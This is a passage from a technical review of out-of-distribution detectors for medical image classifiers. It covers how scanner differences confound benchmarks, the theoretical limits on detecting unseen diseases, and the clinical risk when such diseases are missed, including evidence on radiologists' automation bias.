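Anthony and colleagues explain the effect the same way as the two-feature example. They split the features of the skin lesion network into independent directions and measured how well each separated lesion-coloured ink from other ink. The directions that separated the colours best tended to be those in which ordinary images vary most (rank correlation 0.47). Mahalanobis distance gives these directions little weight, so an unusual colour adds little to the score. This can't be the whole explanation, because the nearest-neighbour score doesn't divide by variance, yet it fell from 86% on red ink to 70% on other colours.

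The explanation also led to a remedy. Anthony and colleagues used the colour charts to find the five feature directions most sensitive to colour, removed them, and tested the detectors on ink. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 64% to 76% for ink unlike the lesions and stayed at about 77% for red ink. Removing ten directions lowered these scores to 59% and 54% respectively, because it also removed useful information. One of the five detectors compared performed worse with the remedy.

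It is a little surprising that the remedy works, since it deletes directions that already have little weight in Mahalanobis distance. Deleting directions can only shorten the distance, so detection must have improved because the scores of ordinary photos fell by more than those of photos with ink. This suggests that ordinary variation had been hiding a signal elsewhere in the features. A developer could try the same remedy for a known nuisance such as colour, but would need example images to find the directions to remove, and there are no such images for an unseen disease.

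Almost all of these tests used marks and objects, not diseases. The closest thing to a new class was ink on metal nuts and pills, with 34 images in total. For the nuts, the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether blue or black is the similar colour. Extending the effect to disease is therefore an inference. If it does extend, a network trained to find bright, enlarged hearts should be better at flagging an unfamiliar bright mass than the dark air of a pneumothorax.

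In the study, most detectors found red marks more easily than black ones, even though red is closer to the colour of a skin lesion. This challenges the common assumption that OOD images become harder to detect as they become more similar to the training data. An unseen disease can be hard to detect because it looks like a known one, or because it has features the network never learned to examine.

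### The best layer depends on the image

A detector can use features from any layer of the network. Early layers respond to edges, brightness and texture in small patches of the image. Later layers combine these into larger patterns and keep more of what helps with the diagnosis. Many detectors use the last layer before the output, where training can remove the most information that doesn't help with the diagnosis.

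*On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) measured Mahalanobis distance after every processing step in networks trained on chest X-rays. In one test, the networks learned to recognize pleural effusion from films without medical devices, and the OOD films showed pacemakers. In another, the networks trained only on films of men, and the OOD films were of women. The table gives the AUROCs for two architectures.

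| OOD films | Network | Last hidden layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers | ResNet18 | 57% | 75% |
| Pacemakers | VGG16 | 56% | 76% |
| Women | ResNet18 | 56% | 72% |
| Women | VGG16 | 55% | 76% |

Using the last hidden layer to detect pacemakers was barely better than guessing, although a pacemaker is a bright metal object that radiologists can easily see. ResNet18, which has residual connections, did about as badly there as VGG16, which has none, so residual connections alone evidently don't keep enough information in the last layer.

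The best layer also differed between the two tests, and it differed again for grey squares and white rings that Anthony and Kamnitsas added to films. They could identify the best layer only because they had the OOD images. A hospital that chooses a layer by testing on pacemakers may end up with a poor layer for detecting something else.

Adding up the distances from all layers avoids having to choose one, but it includes the layers that work poorly. For pacemakers on ResNet18, the sum reached 65%, or 71% without the last hidden layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running four detectors at different depths and flagging a film if any detector does. Each detector needs its own threshold. If each one wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary films and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag 19%.

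### PRISM uses several layers at once

Krumpl and colleagues found the same dependence on layers in OpenMIBOOD. When they trained a detector to weight the layers using example OOD images, the weights were highest for early layers on some tumour-cell sets, middle layers on surgical video and late layers on ordinary photos. The weights changed with the examples, even between two sets of unfamiliar objects used with the same photo classifier.

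PRISM, their own detector, doesn't choose. It averages the features of each selected layer over the image, scales each layer's result to the same length, and joins them into one long list. It then finds the 512 directions in which the training images vary most. Inside those directions it computes a Mahalanobis distance, $s_{\text{proj}}$, and outside them it measures the residual, $s_{\text{res}}$. The detector score is the product:

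$$s_{\text{PRISM}}(x) = s_{\text{proj}}(x) \cdot s_{\text{res}}(x)$$

The residual alone did better on the medical benchmarks, with an average AUROC of 96% compared with 91% for the projected distance. On ordinary photos, the projected distance did better, with 90% compared with 76% for the residual. The medical average includes foreign images as well as near ones, so it doesn't mean that diseases generally appear in the residual.

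The table compares PRISM with three scores that use only the layer before the output. The figures are AUROCs in per cent from Krumpl and colleagues, with near-OOD first and far-OOD second. The near-OOD sets contain more than unseen diseases.

| Detector | Tumour cells (MIDOG) | Surgical video (PhaKIR) | Brain MRI (OASIS-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 63 / 91 | 76 / 51 | 96 / 100 |
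| Nearest neighbour | 62 / 90 | 55 / 38 | 98 / 100 |
| Residual | 66 / 92 | 77 / 57 | 97 / 100 |
| PRISM | 76 / 100 | 85 / 92 | 100 / 100 |

On the near tumour cells, the three single-layer scores are within about 4 points of one another, while PRISM is 10 points above the best of them, so the choice of features mattered more there than the choice of formula. But PRISM's FPR@95 is still 78% on the near tumour cells and 75% on the near surgical videos, even though its AUROC on the videos is 85%.

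Some of PRISM's gain may come from scanner differences in the near tumour sets rather than from disease, since early layers pick up both. Its results on photos support this. For a classifier trained on CIFAR100, the new objects in CIFAR10 are a purer test of unseen classes, because both sets contain the same kind of small photo. PRISM scored 71% on them, while the highest class probability scored 78%. On SSB-Hard, a set of objects that closely resemble ImageNet's classes, PRISM scored 69%, while a version of Mahalanobis distance that uses only the last features scored 75%.

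## How detectable an unseen disease is once scanner differences are removed

If PRISM's early layers respond to the scanner as well as the tumour, part of its near-OOD score comes from scanner differences rather than disease. OpenMIBOOD's tumour slides can help check how much this matters, because some of the unfamiliar tumours came from the same scanner and institution as the training slides and others did not.

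### A new tumour on a familiar scanner

The classifier's training slides show human breast cancer. Gutbrod and colleagues sort the remaining slides into numbered domains. Domain 6a contains a soft-tissue tumour from dogs, so the cell type, species, scanner and institution are all new. Domain 5 contains a human neuroendocrine tumour, which grows from hormone-producing cells. Its slides were made at the same institution as the training slides, with the same scanner and staining protocol, so only the cell type is new.

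The best detector in the benchmark combines Mahalanobis distances from several depths of the network. It separated domain 6a from the training domain almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99%, but reached only 71.5% on domain 5. The table compares it with two detectors that use only the end of the network.

| Domain | What differs from the training slides | Several depths | Mahalanobis, last features | Highest class probability |
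|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | Scanner | 98.6% | 56.9% | 51.7% |
| 1c | Scanner | 99.8% | 60.3% | 55.0% |
| 6a | Cell type, species, scanner, institution | 99.0% | 62.6% | 54.1% |
| 5 | Cell type | 71.5% | 63.7% | 60.2% |
| 7 | Cell type | 73.8% | 52.5% | 53.7% |

Domains 1b and 1c show breast cancer again and differ mainly in the scanner. The best detector flagged this familiar tumour about as reliably as the tumour from dogs, so it could reach 99% without a new disease. Its near-OOD average of 92% combines an average of 99.5% on the five domains with a new scanner and 72.6% on the two without one.

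The difference is even larger at a fixed threshold. To catch 95% of the crops from domain 6a, the detector would wrongly flag 2% of ordinary crops. For domain 5, it would flag 84%. (The published rates are all multiples of 1/251, and the test used 251 ordinary crops, so these must be false alarms and not missed tumours.)

Perhaps the neuroendocrine tumour looks more like breast cancer than the dog tumour does. The other two detectors provide some evidence against this, because they did no worse on domain 5 than on 6a, although they did poorly on both. The 71.5% figure is imprecise because the ordinary test crops come from only five slides. It also isn't an upper limit. The detector learned its layer weights from example OOD crops, and five of the seven domains that supplied them had a new scanner. Different examples might have given more weight to layers that respond to cell type.

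### A detector that only measures brightness

A much simpler detector shows the same thing for three-dimensional scans. *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) presents one that counts how many voxels have each brightness level. It compares this histogram with those of the training scans, using either Mahalanobis distance or the nearest neighbour. Shuffling all the voxels in a scan would leave its histogram unchanged, so the detector can't recognise the shape or position of a tumour.

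They compared it with six deep-learning detectors in 13 tests. The detectors protected networks that outlined lung nodules in chest CT scans or a benign tumour of the balance nerve in brain MRI scans. When the threshold was set to pass 95% of ordinary scans, the nearest-neighbour version missed 25% of OOD scans on average, and the best deep detector missed 31%. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) reports that an early version came second in one track of a public medical OOD challenge.

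One test used glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, as the unseen disease. To limit other differences, Vasiliuk and colleagues kept only scans made with the same MRI setting and scanner model as the training scans. The histogram detector still caught every glioblastoma scan. A large tumour can change a histogram, but so can another hospital's settings or software, and the test can't separate these causes. The researchers write that they "cannot state with certainty" that the difference they name in each test is the only one.

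The histogram detector was much weaker on CT than on MRI, missing 54% of scans showing Covid-19 and 88% of chest scans from other scanners. A change of hospital is easier to see on MRI, probably because MRI brightness, unlike CT brightness, doesn't follow a calibrated scale.

Vasiliuk and colleagues recommend running simple detectors like this one on any new test. If counting bright and dark voxels is enough to find the OOD scans, a deep detector's success on the same scans is not evidence that it recognised the disease.

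### Two ways to build a test

Researchers usually get images of an unseen disease by borrowing them from another dataset or by holding out one class of the dataset they train on. Borrowing gives them plenty of cases, including diseases that the original dataset lacks, but the scanner, site and patient group change along with the disease. It can also make detectors look worse than they are, because borrowed images may show a disease the classifier was trained to recognize. For example, a glaucoma dataset may include patients who also have diabetic retinopathy, and if the classifier was trained on that disease, the test would wrongly count accepting their images as an error.

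Testing on a class held out from the training dataset removes most differences between sources. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* uses held-out classes for its near-OOD tests and other datasets for its far-OOD tests. Its detector adds noise to an image in five steps and measures how a diffusion model responds. The average AUROC was 83% on held-out classes and 94% on other datasets. But held-out classes aren't always hard to detect. Their AUROC ranged from 65% for one set of microscope images to 92% for another, with skin lesions at 77%.

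Some of these near-OOD tests, however, measure only whether a detector can tell diseased images from healthy ones. When a dataset has only two classes, the paper treats healthy images as ordinary and diseased ones as OOD. A detector that passes such a test might flag known diseases as readily as unseen ones. Hong and colleagues leave this kind of detector out of their survey because its main task is to find disease, not to safeguard another model.

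A held-out class can also differ from the other classes in ways that aren't part of the disease. A public dataset may combine images from several hospitals that see different diseases. Patients who are too ill to stand have their chest X-rayed in bed, from the front instead of from behind. Many patients with a pneumothorax already have a chest drain when the X-ray is taken, and flagging the drain would count as detecting the disease.

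#### Patients with several diseases

Suppose a patient has both a pneumothorax, which is the held-out disease, and an enlarged heart, which the classifier knows. If the researchers put the patient's X-ray in the training data, the detector learns to treat signs of a pneumothorax as ordinary. If they put it in the unseen group, the classifier's answer, "enlarged heart," is correct but incomplete, and it is unclear whether accepting the X-ray is an error. Berger and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding such X-rays. That makes the result easier to interpret, but it leaves out patients whom a hospital would have to diagnose.

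#### Errors in the labels

Software extracts the labels of many large X-ray collections from radiologists' written reports, so some are wrong. Suppose a share $a$ of the supposed unseen-disease films actually belong with the ordinary ones, and a share $b$ of the supposed ordinary films actually show the unseen disease. If these films score like the group they really belong to, a detector with a true AUROC of $A$ will appear to have

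$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)(A - 0.5)$$

If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, a true AUROC of 90% is measured as 82%. Label errors therefore lower a good detector's score, while a change of scanner usually raises a poor one's. When a test has both flaws, its score is hard to correct in either direction.

#### Tuning on the answer

A detector also looks better than it is if developers tune it on the kind of OOD image used in the test. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) proposed three datasets instead of two. The first supplies ordinary images, the second OOD images for choosing the threshold and other settings, and the third different OOD images for the test. They rotated the datasets through these roles, which gave 308 combinations for each method.

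Tests with only two datasets gave more optimistic results. Under the stricter test, accuracy fell towards chance as the images became larger and more realistic. The images were everyday photos, digits and letters, so the problem is not specific to medicine.

In Vasiliuk's comparison, one detector was trained on scans with artificial anomalies pasted into them. It missed 11% of CT scans with artificially damaged patches, which resemble its training examples, but 88% of MRI scans with simulated interference across the whole image.

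### What a clean test holds constant

A clean test of unseen diseases would change only the disease and hold constant the other things that Hong and colleagues say can differ between medical images, such as the imaging view and the patient group. Researchers would take the known and unseen cases from the same scanners over the same period and match them for age, sex, imaging view and visible devices such as drains. Radiologists would check both sets of labels, and developers would tune the detector on other diseases or on none.

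Two controls would help interpret the result. The first is to run the histogram detector on the same images, where it should do no better than guessing unless the disease changes the overall brightness. The second is to run the detector under test on known diseases from a second scanner, as in domains 1b and 1c, to measure how much its scores change because of equipment alone.

Matching has limits, because some diseases mostly affect older people or change how a patient can be scanned. Still, this test is closer to clinical practice than one that uses a borrowed dataset, because patients with a disease the classifier wasn't trained to recognize are usually scanned on the same machines as other patients.

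No test described so far meets every condition. In the tests that come closest to matching equipment and site, results range from near chance for most detectors on held-out chest X-ray findings to an AUROC of 93% for ZIO on unseen brain tumours. Some unseen diseases can therefore still be detected once scanner differences are removed, but much of the evidence that detectors can find unseen diseases comes from tests where the scanners differed.

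### The ceiling set by overlap

A detector can also fail a clean test because the images themselves don't contain enough information. Call the distribution of ordinary images $P_{\text{in}}$ and that of unseen-disease images $P_{\text{out}}$. Any detector with a threshold flags some set of images $S$. It catches a share $P_{\text{out}}(S)$ of the unseen disease and correctly accepts a share $1 - P_{\text{in}}(S)$ of the ordinary images. The average of the two is its balanced accuracy:

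$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1 + P_{\text{out}}(S) - P_{\text{in}}(S)}{2}$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value that $P_{\text{out}}(S) - P_{\text{in}}(S)$ can take for any set $S$. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore

$$\frac{1 + \text{TV}}{2}$$

TV ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical and no detector can beat 50%, to 1, when they don't overlap and a perfect detector exists.

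Suppose 70% of the films with an unseen disease are indistinguishable from ordinary ones, perhaps because the disease is at an early stage, and the other 30% are unmistakable. TV is then 0.3, and the best balanced accuracy is 65%. The best AUROC is also 0.65. When a random unseen-disease film meets a random ordinary one, it is unmistakable 30% of the time and outscores the ordinary film. In the other 70% of pairs, the result is a coin toss:

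$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

The same TV can go with different best AUROCs. If 30% of the ordinary films could also be identified as ordinary with certainty, TV would still be 0.3, but the best AUROC would rise to about 0.76.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.65 could be useful here, because it could flag the unmistakable 30% of films showing the unseen disease with no false alarms. But to catch 95% of the diseased films, it would also have to flag 65 of every 70 that look ordinary. Those are indistinguishable from ordinary films, so it would flag the same share of ordinary films, or about 371 of the 400 that a department reads in a day.

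Better features can't raise this ceiling. Any rule that uses features is also a rule about which images to flag, so the definition of TV already covers it. Features can lose information from an image, as in feature collapse, but can't add any. Shrinking an image can lose information before the features are computed. *Diffusion Trajectories* resizes all its images to 128 by 128 pixels, which could erase a hairline fracture. A sharper image, an earlier film of the same patient or a blood test can raise the ceiling by adding information that the original image lacks.

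To check whether a detector with a low score has reached the ceiling, one can train an ordinary classifier on labelled examples of the unseen disease and test it on new patients. If the classifier separates the disease well, the image contains the information and the detector failed to use it. Shi and colleagues ran a rough version of this test when they trained a small classifier on 200 labelled studies.

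### What a detector can learn from ordinary images

Developers lack labelled examples of an unseen disease. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked what is possible without them. They call detection learnable if some training method, given only ordinary images, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error as the number of images grows. The same method must do this for every combination of ordinary and out-of-distribution images under consideration.

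Detection isn't learnable if every combination is allowed, partly because ordinary and diseased films can overlap. In the earlier example, a detector that accepts every film that could be either misses 70% of the unseen disease, while one that flags all such films flags every ordinary film. Accepting them gives fewer errors when less than about 59% of incoming films show the unseen disease, and flagging them gives fewer errors above that. The ordinary training films contain no information about how common the disease will be, so no method can learn the better choice for every case.

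This obstacle matters less in a hospital than in the theorem, because unseen diseases are rarely that common. When they are less common, accepting the look-alike films produces the fewest errors, but the detector still misses 70% of patients with the disease.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even when no image could belong to both groups. A new film always differs in some way from the limited number in the training set. Without further assumptions, the training set gives no basis for deciding whether that difference is normal variation or disease. Fang and colleagues also find that standard neural networks can learn detection in this setting only if the number of possible images is finite. The number of possible digital X-rays is finite, but it is so large that this offers no practical guarantee.

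With enough training images and under mild conditions, a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds if a minimum distance separates ordinary images from OOD ones. Many foreign images have such a gap, since a photo of a cat is far from any chest film. But a film with a faint fracture can be almost identical to a film of the same patient without one, so the gap may not exist. Fang and colleagues conclude that near-OOD detection "may be not learnable" and leave open when it is feasible.

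An extended version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so the difficulty doesn't come only from choosing a threshold.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more optimistic conclusion by letting the number of training images needed depend on the data, rather than fixing one number for every case. A lack of overlap between the groups is still not enough by itself to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture from the earlier work. But detection becomes learnable if there is a gap between the groups, or, even without a gap, if the density of either group changes smoothly. Smoothness helps because a smooth density must fade out near its boundary, so few images lie where mistakes are most likely.

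These theorems concern guarantees across whole families of possible data. They don't predict a detector's score on pneumothorax or rule out a detector that works well on many real diseases. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties that the worst cases lack.

### Why no detector is best against every disease

For a fixed set of ordinary images, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable only if a single rule comes close to the lowest possible error for every disease considered. Two diseases are enough to violate this condition. Suppose the brightness of ordinary films follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One unseen disease makes the lungs 2 units whiter on average, and another makes them 2 units darker, with the same spread. The table gives the AUROC of three simple detectors.

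| Detector flags | Whitening disease | Darkening disease |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually white lungs | 92% | 8% |
| Unusually dark lungs | 8% | 92% |
| Either | 86% | 86% |

Flagging both extremes is the sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know which disease will appear, but it detects each disease less well than a detector designed for that disease. This disadvantage grows with the number of ways a disease could differ. Suppose the detector measures 50 independent features instead of one, and the disease shifts a single feature by 2. A detector that treats all 50 alike reaches only about 61%, because random variation in the other 49 hides the shift. A detector designed to look for a shift in that feature and direction still reaches 92%.

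Every detector score depends on an assumption about what an unseen disease will look like. Mahalanobis distance, for example, gives more weight to changes in directions where ordinary images vary little. Such an assumption can work well for one group of diseases but not for others, so tests should report results for each disease separately.

### Diseases that experts can and cannot see

A radiologist can usually see a large pneumothorax on a chest X-ray, even one that a detector accepts. Other conditions may leave no visible sign. A patient can test positive for Covid-19 and have a normal chest X-ray, which a dataset labelled from laboratory tests will still list as Covid-19. If a detector accepts both images, both count as misses, but a better detector could catch only the pneumothorax.

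Radiologists can help measure how much of a detector's error comes from the detector rather than the images. Suppose they see only the films, without names, histories or other results, and separate an unseen disease from the known ones with 90% balanced accuracy. The best possible balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two groups of films, so TV must be at least 0.8. If a detector gets 60% on the same films, at least 30 points of its shortfall come from the detector.

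If experts can't see a disease in an image, that is weaker evidence of class overlap. Networks can tell men's retinal photographs from women's, which eye doctors can't do by looking, so a disease that experts can't see might still leave a trace that a network could use. If a classifier trained on many labelled examples also fails, overlap becomes the more likely explanation. Hong and colleagues count class overlap as a cause of uncertainty that more training data can't reduce. For patients whose images fall in the overlap, a doctor needs a different test, such as a CT scan, a biopsy or laboratory work.

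## Why missed unseen diseases carry the clinical risk

A doctor orders a second test only after suspecting that the first image hasn't settled the diagnosis. If the detector accepts an image of an unseen disease and the classifier returns a plausible label, nobody may suspect anything. The harm depends on how often such images arrive, how often the detector accepts them, how often nobody catches the error, and how badly the error hurts the patient.

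### Four factors

Multiplying the four factors gives the expected harm. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary hospital where radiologists review the classifier's results. The numbers are illustrative, and each percentage applies to the images left over from the row above.

| | Foreign images | Unseen diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive, per 100,000 images | 100 | 2,000 |
| Detector accepts them | 5%, leaving 5 | 70%, leaving 1,400 |
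| Nobody else notices | 2%, leaving 0.1 | 40%, leaving 560 |
| The error causes serious harm | 10%, leaving 0.01 | 10%, leaving 56 |

In this example, unseen diseases cause 5,600 times as much serious harm as foreign images. They arrive 20 times as often, the detector misses them 14 times as often, and a missed case is 20 times as likely to get past the people and other checks and cause serious harm. If the detector caught unseen diseases as reliably as it catches foreign images, the number of patients seriously harmed would fall from 56 to 4, which is still 400 times the number harmed by foreign images.

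The detector tests described so far measure only the acceptance rates. Evidence on the other factors comes from patient records, experiments with radiologists and trials of working devices.

### Many rare diseases add up

Diseases missing from the training labels are often individually rare, but there are many of them. Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, studied 14,427 teledermatology cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. They treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each as known, and these made up about 80% of the collection. The other 199 conditions had 3,130 cases in total, an average of about 16 each.

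Each of the rarer conditions therefore accounted for about one case in 900 on average, but together they accounted for more than one in five. A clinic that saw 30 such patients a day would see about six whose condition was not among the 26. Developers can reduce that share by adding labels, but some of the rarer conditions had only one case in the collection, far too few to train on.

Unseen diseases can also be common ones that developers never meant to cover. *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network* describes 10,540 eye screenings of adequate quality. Of these, 22.0% showed diabetic eye disease and 11.5% showed findings not specific to diabetes, most often suspected macular degeneration or signs of glaucoma. A classifier trained only on diabetic retinopathy has no label for those findings.

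Foreign images arrive because of mistakes, such as a file sent to the wrong program, so their number depends on a hospital's software and staff. A faulty routing rule could raise that number sharply by sending hundreds of CT slices to an X-ray classifier in one morning, but the sudden run of absurd results would be easy to notice.

### A wrong organ is easier to notice than a wrong diagnosis

Medical image files normally have a header that records the scan type and body part, so a simple rule can keep a CT slice away from an X-ray classifier. Headers are sometimes blank or wrong, but the technician who took the image and the doctor who reads it can still catch the error. Anyone can see that "enlarged heart" is the wrong answer for a wrist. But if a frontal chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax that the classifier wasn't trained to detect, "enlarged heart" looks like any other result, and the doctor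 has to find the pneumothorax independently to know that the classifier missed it.

Radiologists can often find a disease that an AI tool misses, but seeing the tool's wrong result makes them worse at it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The researchers analysed 60 cases, including 14 in which the tool had missed a cancer. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also examined these cases slightly less thoroughly with the tool.

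An unseen disease that triggers no warning puts the reader in a similar position. The parallel isn't exact, because the tool in the experiment was built to find breast cancer, and readers might rely less on a tool for diseases they know it doesn't cover. The 14 cases were also deliberately selected, so the 39% doesn't represent routine screening. Still, the readers missed 29% of these cancers without the tool and 61% with it, and the illustrative 40% in the table is between those rates.

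The same readers did better when the tool marked a harmless area, correctly clearing 39% of those cases with the tool and 21% without it. A false negative from the AI may therefore be more dangerous than a false positive, at least for readers like these.

Radiologists also follow wrong labels. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

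| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Other evidence supports the direction of the effect. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

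Experience helps more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, on some of which an AI tool had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these falsely marked scans as unremarkable without the tool and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the tool.

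Even without AI, people can miss what they aren't looking for. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction* describes an experiment in which radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, many times larger than an average nodule, in one of the scans, and 83% of the radiologists didn't report it. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five such radiology studies, some of which used unexpected but clinically relevant findings, such as a large breast mass. A radiologist who is checking whether the classifier was right about an enlarged heart may miss other diseases in the same way.

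### What a miss costs

Guha Roy and colleagues tried to weigh each kind of error by its severity. Their classifier either names one of the 26 common conditions or abstains, and they assign a penalty to each outcome.

| True condition | Classifier names a common condition | Classifier abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Unseen | 1 | 0 |

Abstaining on a common condition carries half the penalty of a wrong answer because the user can still seek advice elsewhere. A dermatologist checked the penalties, which the researchers describe as rough approximations.

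These penalties determine when the classifier should abstain. If it is always right about common conditions, and an image has a probability $q$ of showing an unseen one, then the average penalty is $q$ for naming a condition and $0.5(1-q)$ for abstaining. The two are equal at $q = 1/3$, so the classifier should abstain whenever the chance of an unseen condition is above one in three.

The researchers compared their best combination of five networks, which had trained on examples of other rare conditions, with a simpler baseline. The combination had a lower cost than the baseline at every detection rate for unseen conditions, and its cost was lowest at the threshold that caught 92% of them. Given its overall AUROC of 83%, and assuming the scores for common and unseen conditions follow bell curves of equal width, that threshold would also flag about half of the patients with common conditions.

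The best threshold would probably be less strict in a clinic. Unseen conditions made up 44% of the test cases (937 of 2,129), but only 22% of the full collection. When they are less common, the same score corresponds to a lower $q$, so the model should abstain less often, even though it will miss more of them.

A larger problem is that every miss has a penalty of 1, whether the condition is a harmless blemish or a fatal cancer. If the penalty for missing a dangerous disease were 10, the break-even point would solve $10q = 0.5(1-q)$, which gives $q = 1/21$. The classifier should then abstain at about a 5% chance of an unseen disease instead of 33%. But a detector doesn't identify the unseen disease, so developers can't apply the lower threshold only to dangerous ones and have to choose a single threshold for all of them.

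Guha Roy and colleagues examined severity separately. Dermatologists grouped the 65 unseen conditions in the test set by the worst that could happen without treatment. The table gives the AUROC for each group.

| Worst outcome if untreated | Unseen cases | Baseline | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk: no injury, or temporary discomfort | 577 | 75.1% | 83.3% |
| Medium risk: injury that needs treatment to prevent permanent impairment | 296 | 77.9% | 81.4% |
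| High risk: permanent impairment, life-threatening injury or death | 64 | 81.6% | 89.2% |

Both systems detected the high-risk conditions best, which is evidence against the idea that detectors mostly miss dangerous diseases. With only 64 cases, the 89.2% could be off by about 5 points in either direction by chance. The high-risk group is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes hives, which are rarely fatal. If the test set's mix of risks holds for the whole collection, about one patient in 70 had a high-risk condition outside the 26 labels.

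### A wrong label can still lead to the right clinic

When the detector misses an unseen disease, the patient may still see a specialist if the classifier labels the image abnormal, even for the wrong reason. The outcome therefore depends on which wrong label the classifier assigns.

When skin cancer algorithms see a disease they weren't trained on, they often pick an alarming diagnosis. In the 2019 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a public competition, teams trained algorithms on 25,331 magnified photos of skin lesions with eight diagnoses. The 8,238 test images also included other conditions, which the algorithms were supposed to put in a ninth category, "not trained". *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports that the top 25 algorithms did this for only 11% of those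 images, the same as guessing among nine categories. The winning algorithm did so for 1.6%.

On a subset of the test images, 18 expert dermatologists correctly classified only 26% of the conditions the algorithms hadn't been trained on, but the algorithms managed just 6%. The algorithms beat the experts in most of the trained categories, so this was a rare case where human review improved on the software.

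The top 25 algorithms gave a malignant label to 47% of the images of conditions they weren't trained on, most often basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Most of these images showed benign inflammation or scars, many of them pink like the cancer. The main harm to these patients would be worry and an unnecessary biopsy. The algorithms labeled another 27% benign, which was mostly harmless here but would be dangerous if the unseen disease were a cancer.

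Medical Xpress (2021) reports a test on such cancers by Lloyd Steele and colleagues. They gave a consumer app images of two rare, aggressive cancers: Merkel cell carcinoma, and amelanotic melanoma, which lacks a melanoma's usual dark pigment. The app was a certified medical device in Europe, and its advertising promised to diagnose 95% of skin cancers, according to esanum's *Skin cancer detection apps disappoint in rare lesion recognition*. It rated 5 of the 28 Merkel cell carcinomas (18%) and 23% of the 35 amelanotic melanomas as low risk. (The reports give the second count as seven, but 23% of 35 is eight, which also fits the app's overall sensitivity.)

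The app rated 79% of the rare cancers as high risk, but it also rated 62% of the benign lesions as high risk, according to dermsquared's *Skin Cancer App Fails to Identify Rare, Aggressive Cancers*. Averaging its sensitivity of 79% and its specificity of 38% gives a balanced accuracy of 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The app caught most of the rare cancers largely because it rated most lesions as high risk. These cancers were also not necessarily unseen, since the app's training data may have included some examples of both.

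#### Eye screening refers some unseen diseases

The best evidence that wrong labels can help patients comes from eye screening. Martin, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Ocular biomarkers*, ran three approved algorithms for diabetic retinopathy on retinal photographs of 433 people with high blood pressure. At least one algorithm flagged 29 people who didn't have diabetes. Retina specialists examined those 29 images, and 28 showed something that called for treatment or a change in lifestyle, usually damage from high blood pressure.

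The algorithm built to find only diabetic retinopathy flagged 24 of the 29. One that also covers macular degeneration flagged 13, and one that covers both diseases and glaucoma flagged 8. Martin and colleagues suggest that training on fewer diseases leaves an algorithm more responsive to abnormalities in general. But there were only three algorithms, and they came from different companies, so other differences between them could also explain the pattern.

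The study can't show how often the algorithms missed other diseases because the specialists graded only the false alarms, not the 251 images that all three algorithms classified as clear. The patients were also at high risk of retinal damage that resembles diabetic retinopathy.

That resemblance seems to matter a great deal. *AI in the Shadows* (Das, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) tested a smartphone-based system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, macular degeneration and glaucoma on 98 cancer patients in New Delhi. Eight patients had leukaemic retinopathy, in which leukaemia causes bleeding and pale spots in the retina, and the system labelled all eight as diabetic retinopathy. Five others had optic atrophy, a loss of nerve fibres that can result from a tumour pressing on the optic nerve. The system missed all five, although the pale nerve was clear on examination.

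The eight leukaemia patients would at least be referred to an eye specialist, who could correct the label. The system gave no reason to refer the five with optic atrophy. These are small numbers from one clinic, but they show two different errors that a detector's miss rate counts together. An unseen disease that looks like a known one tends to lead to a wrong diagnosis and a referral, while a patient whose disease doesn't may be wrongly cleared.

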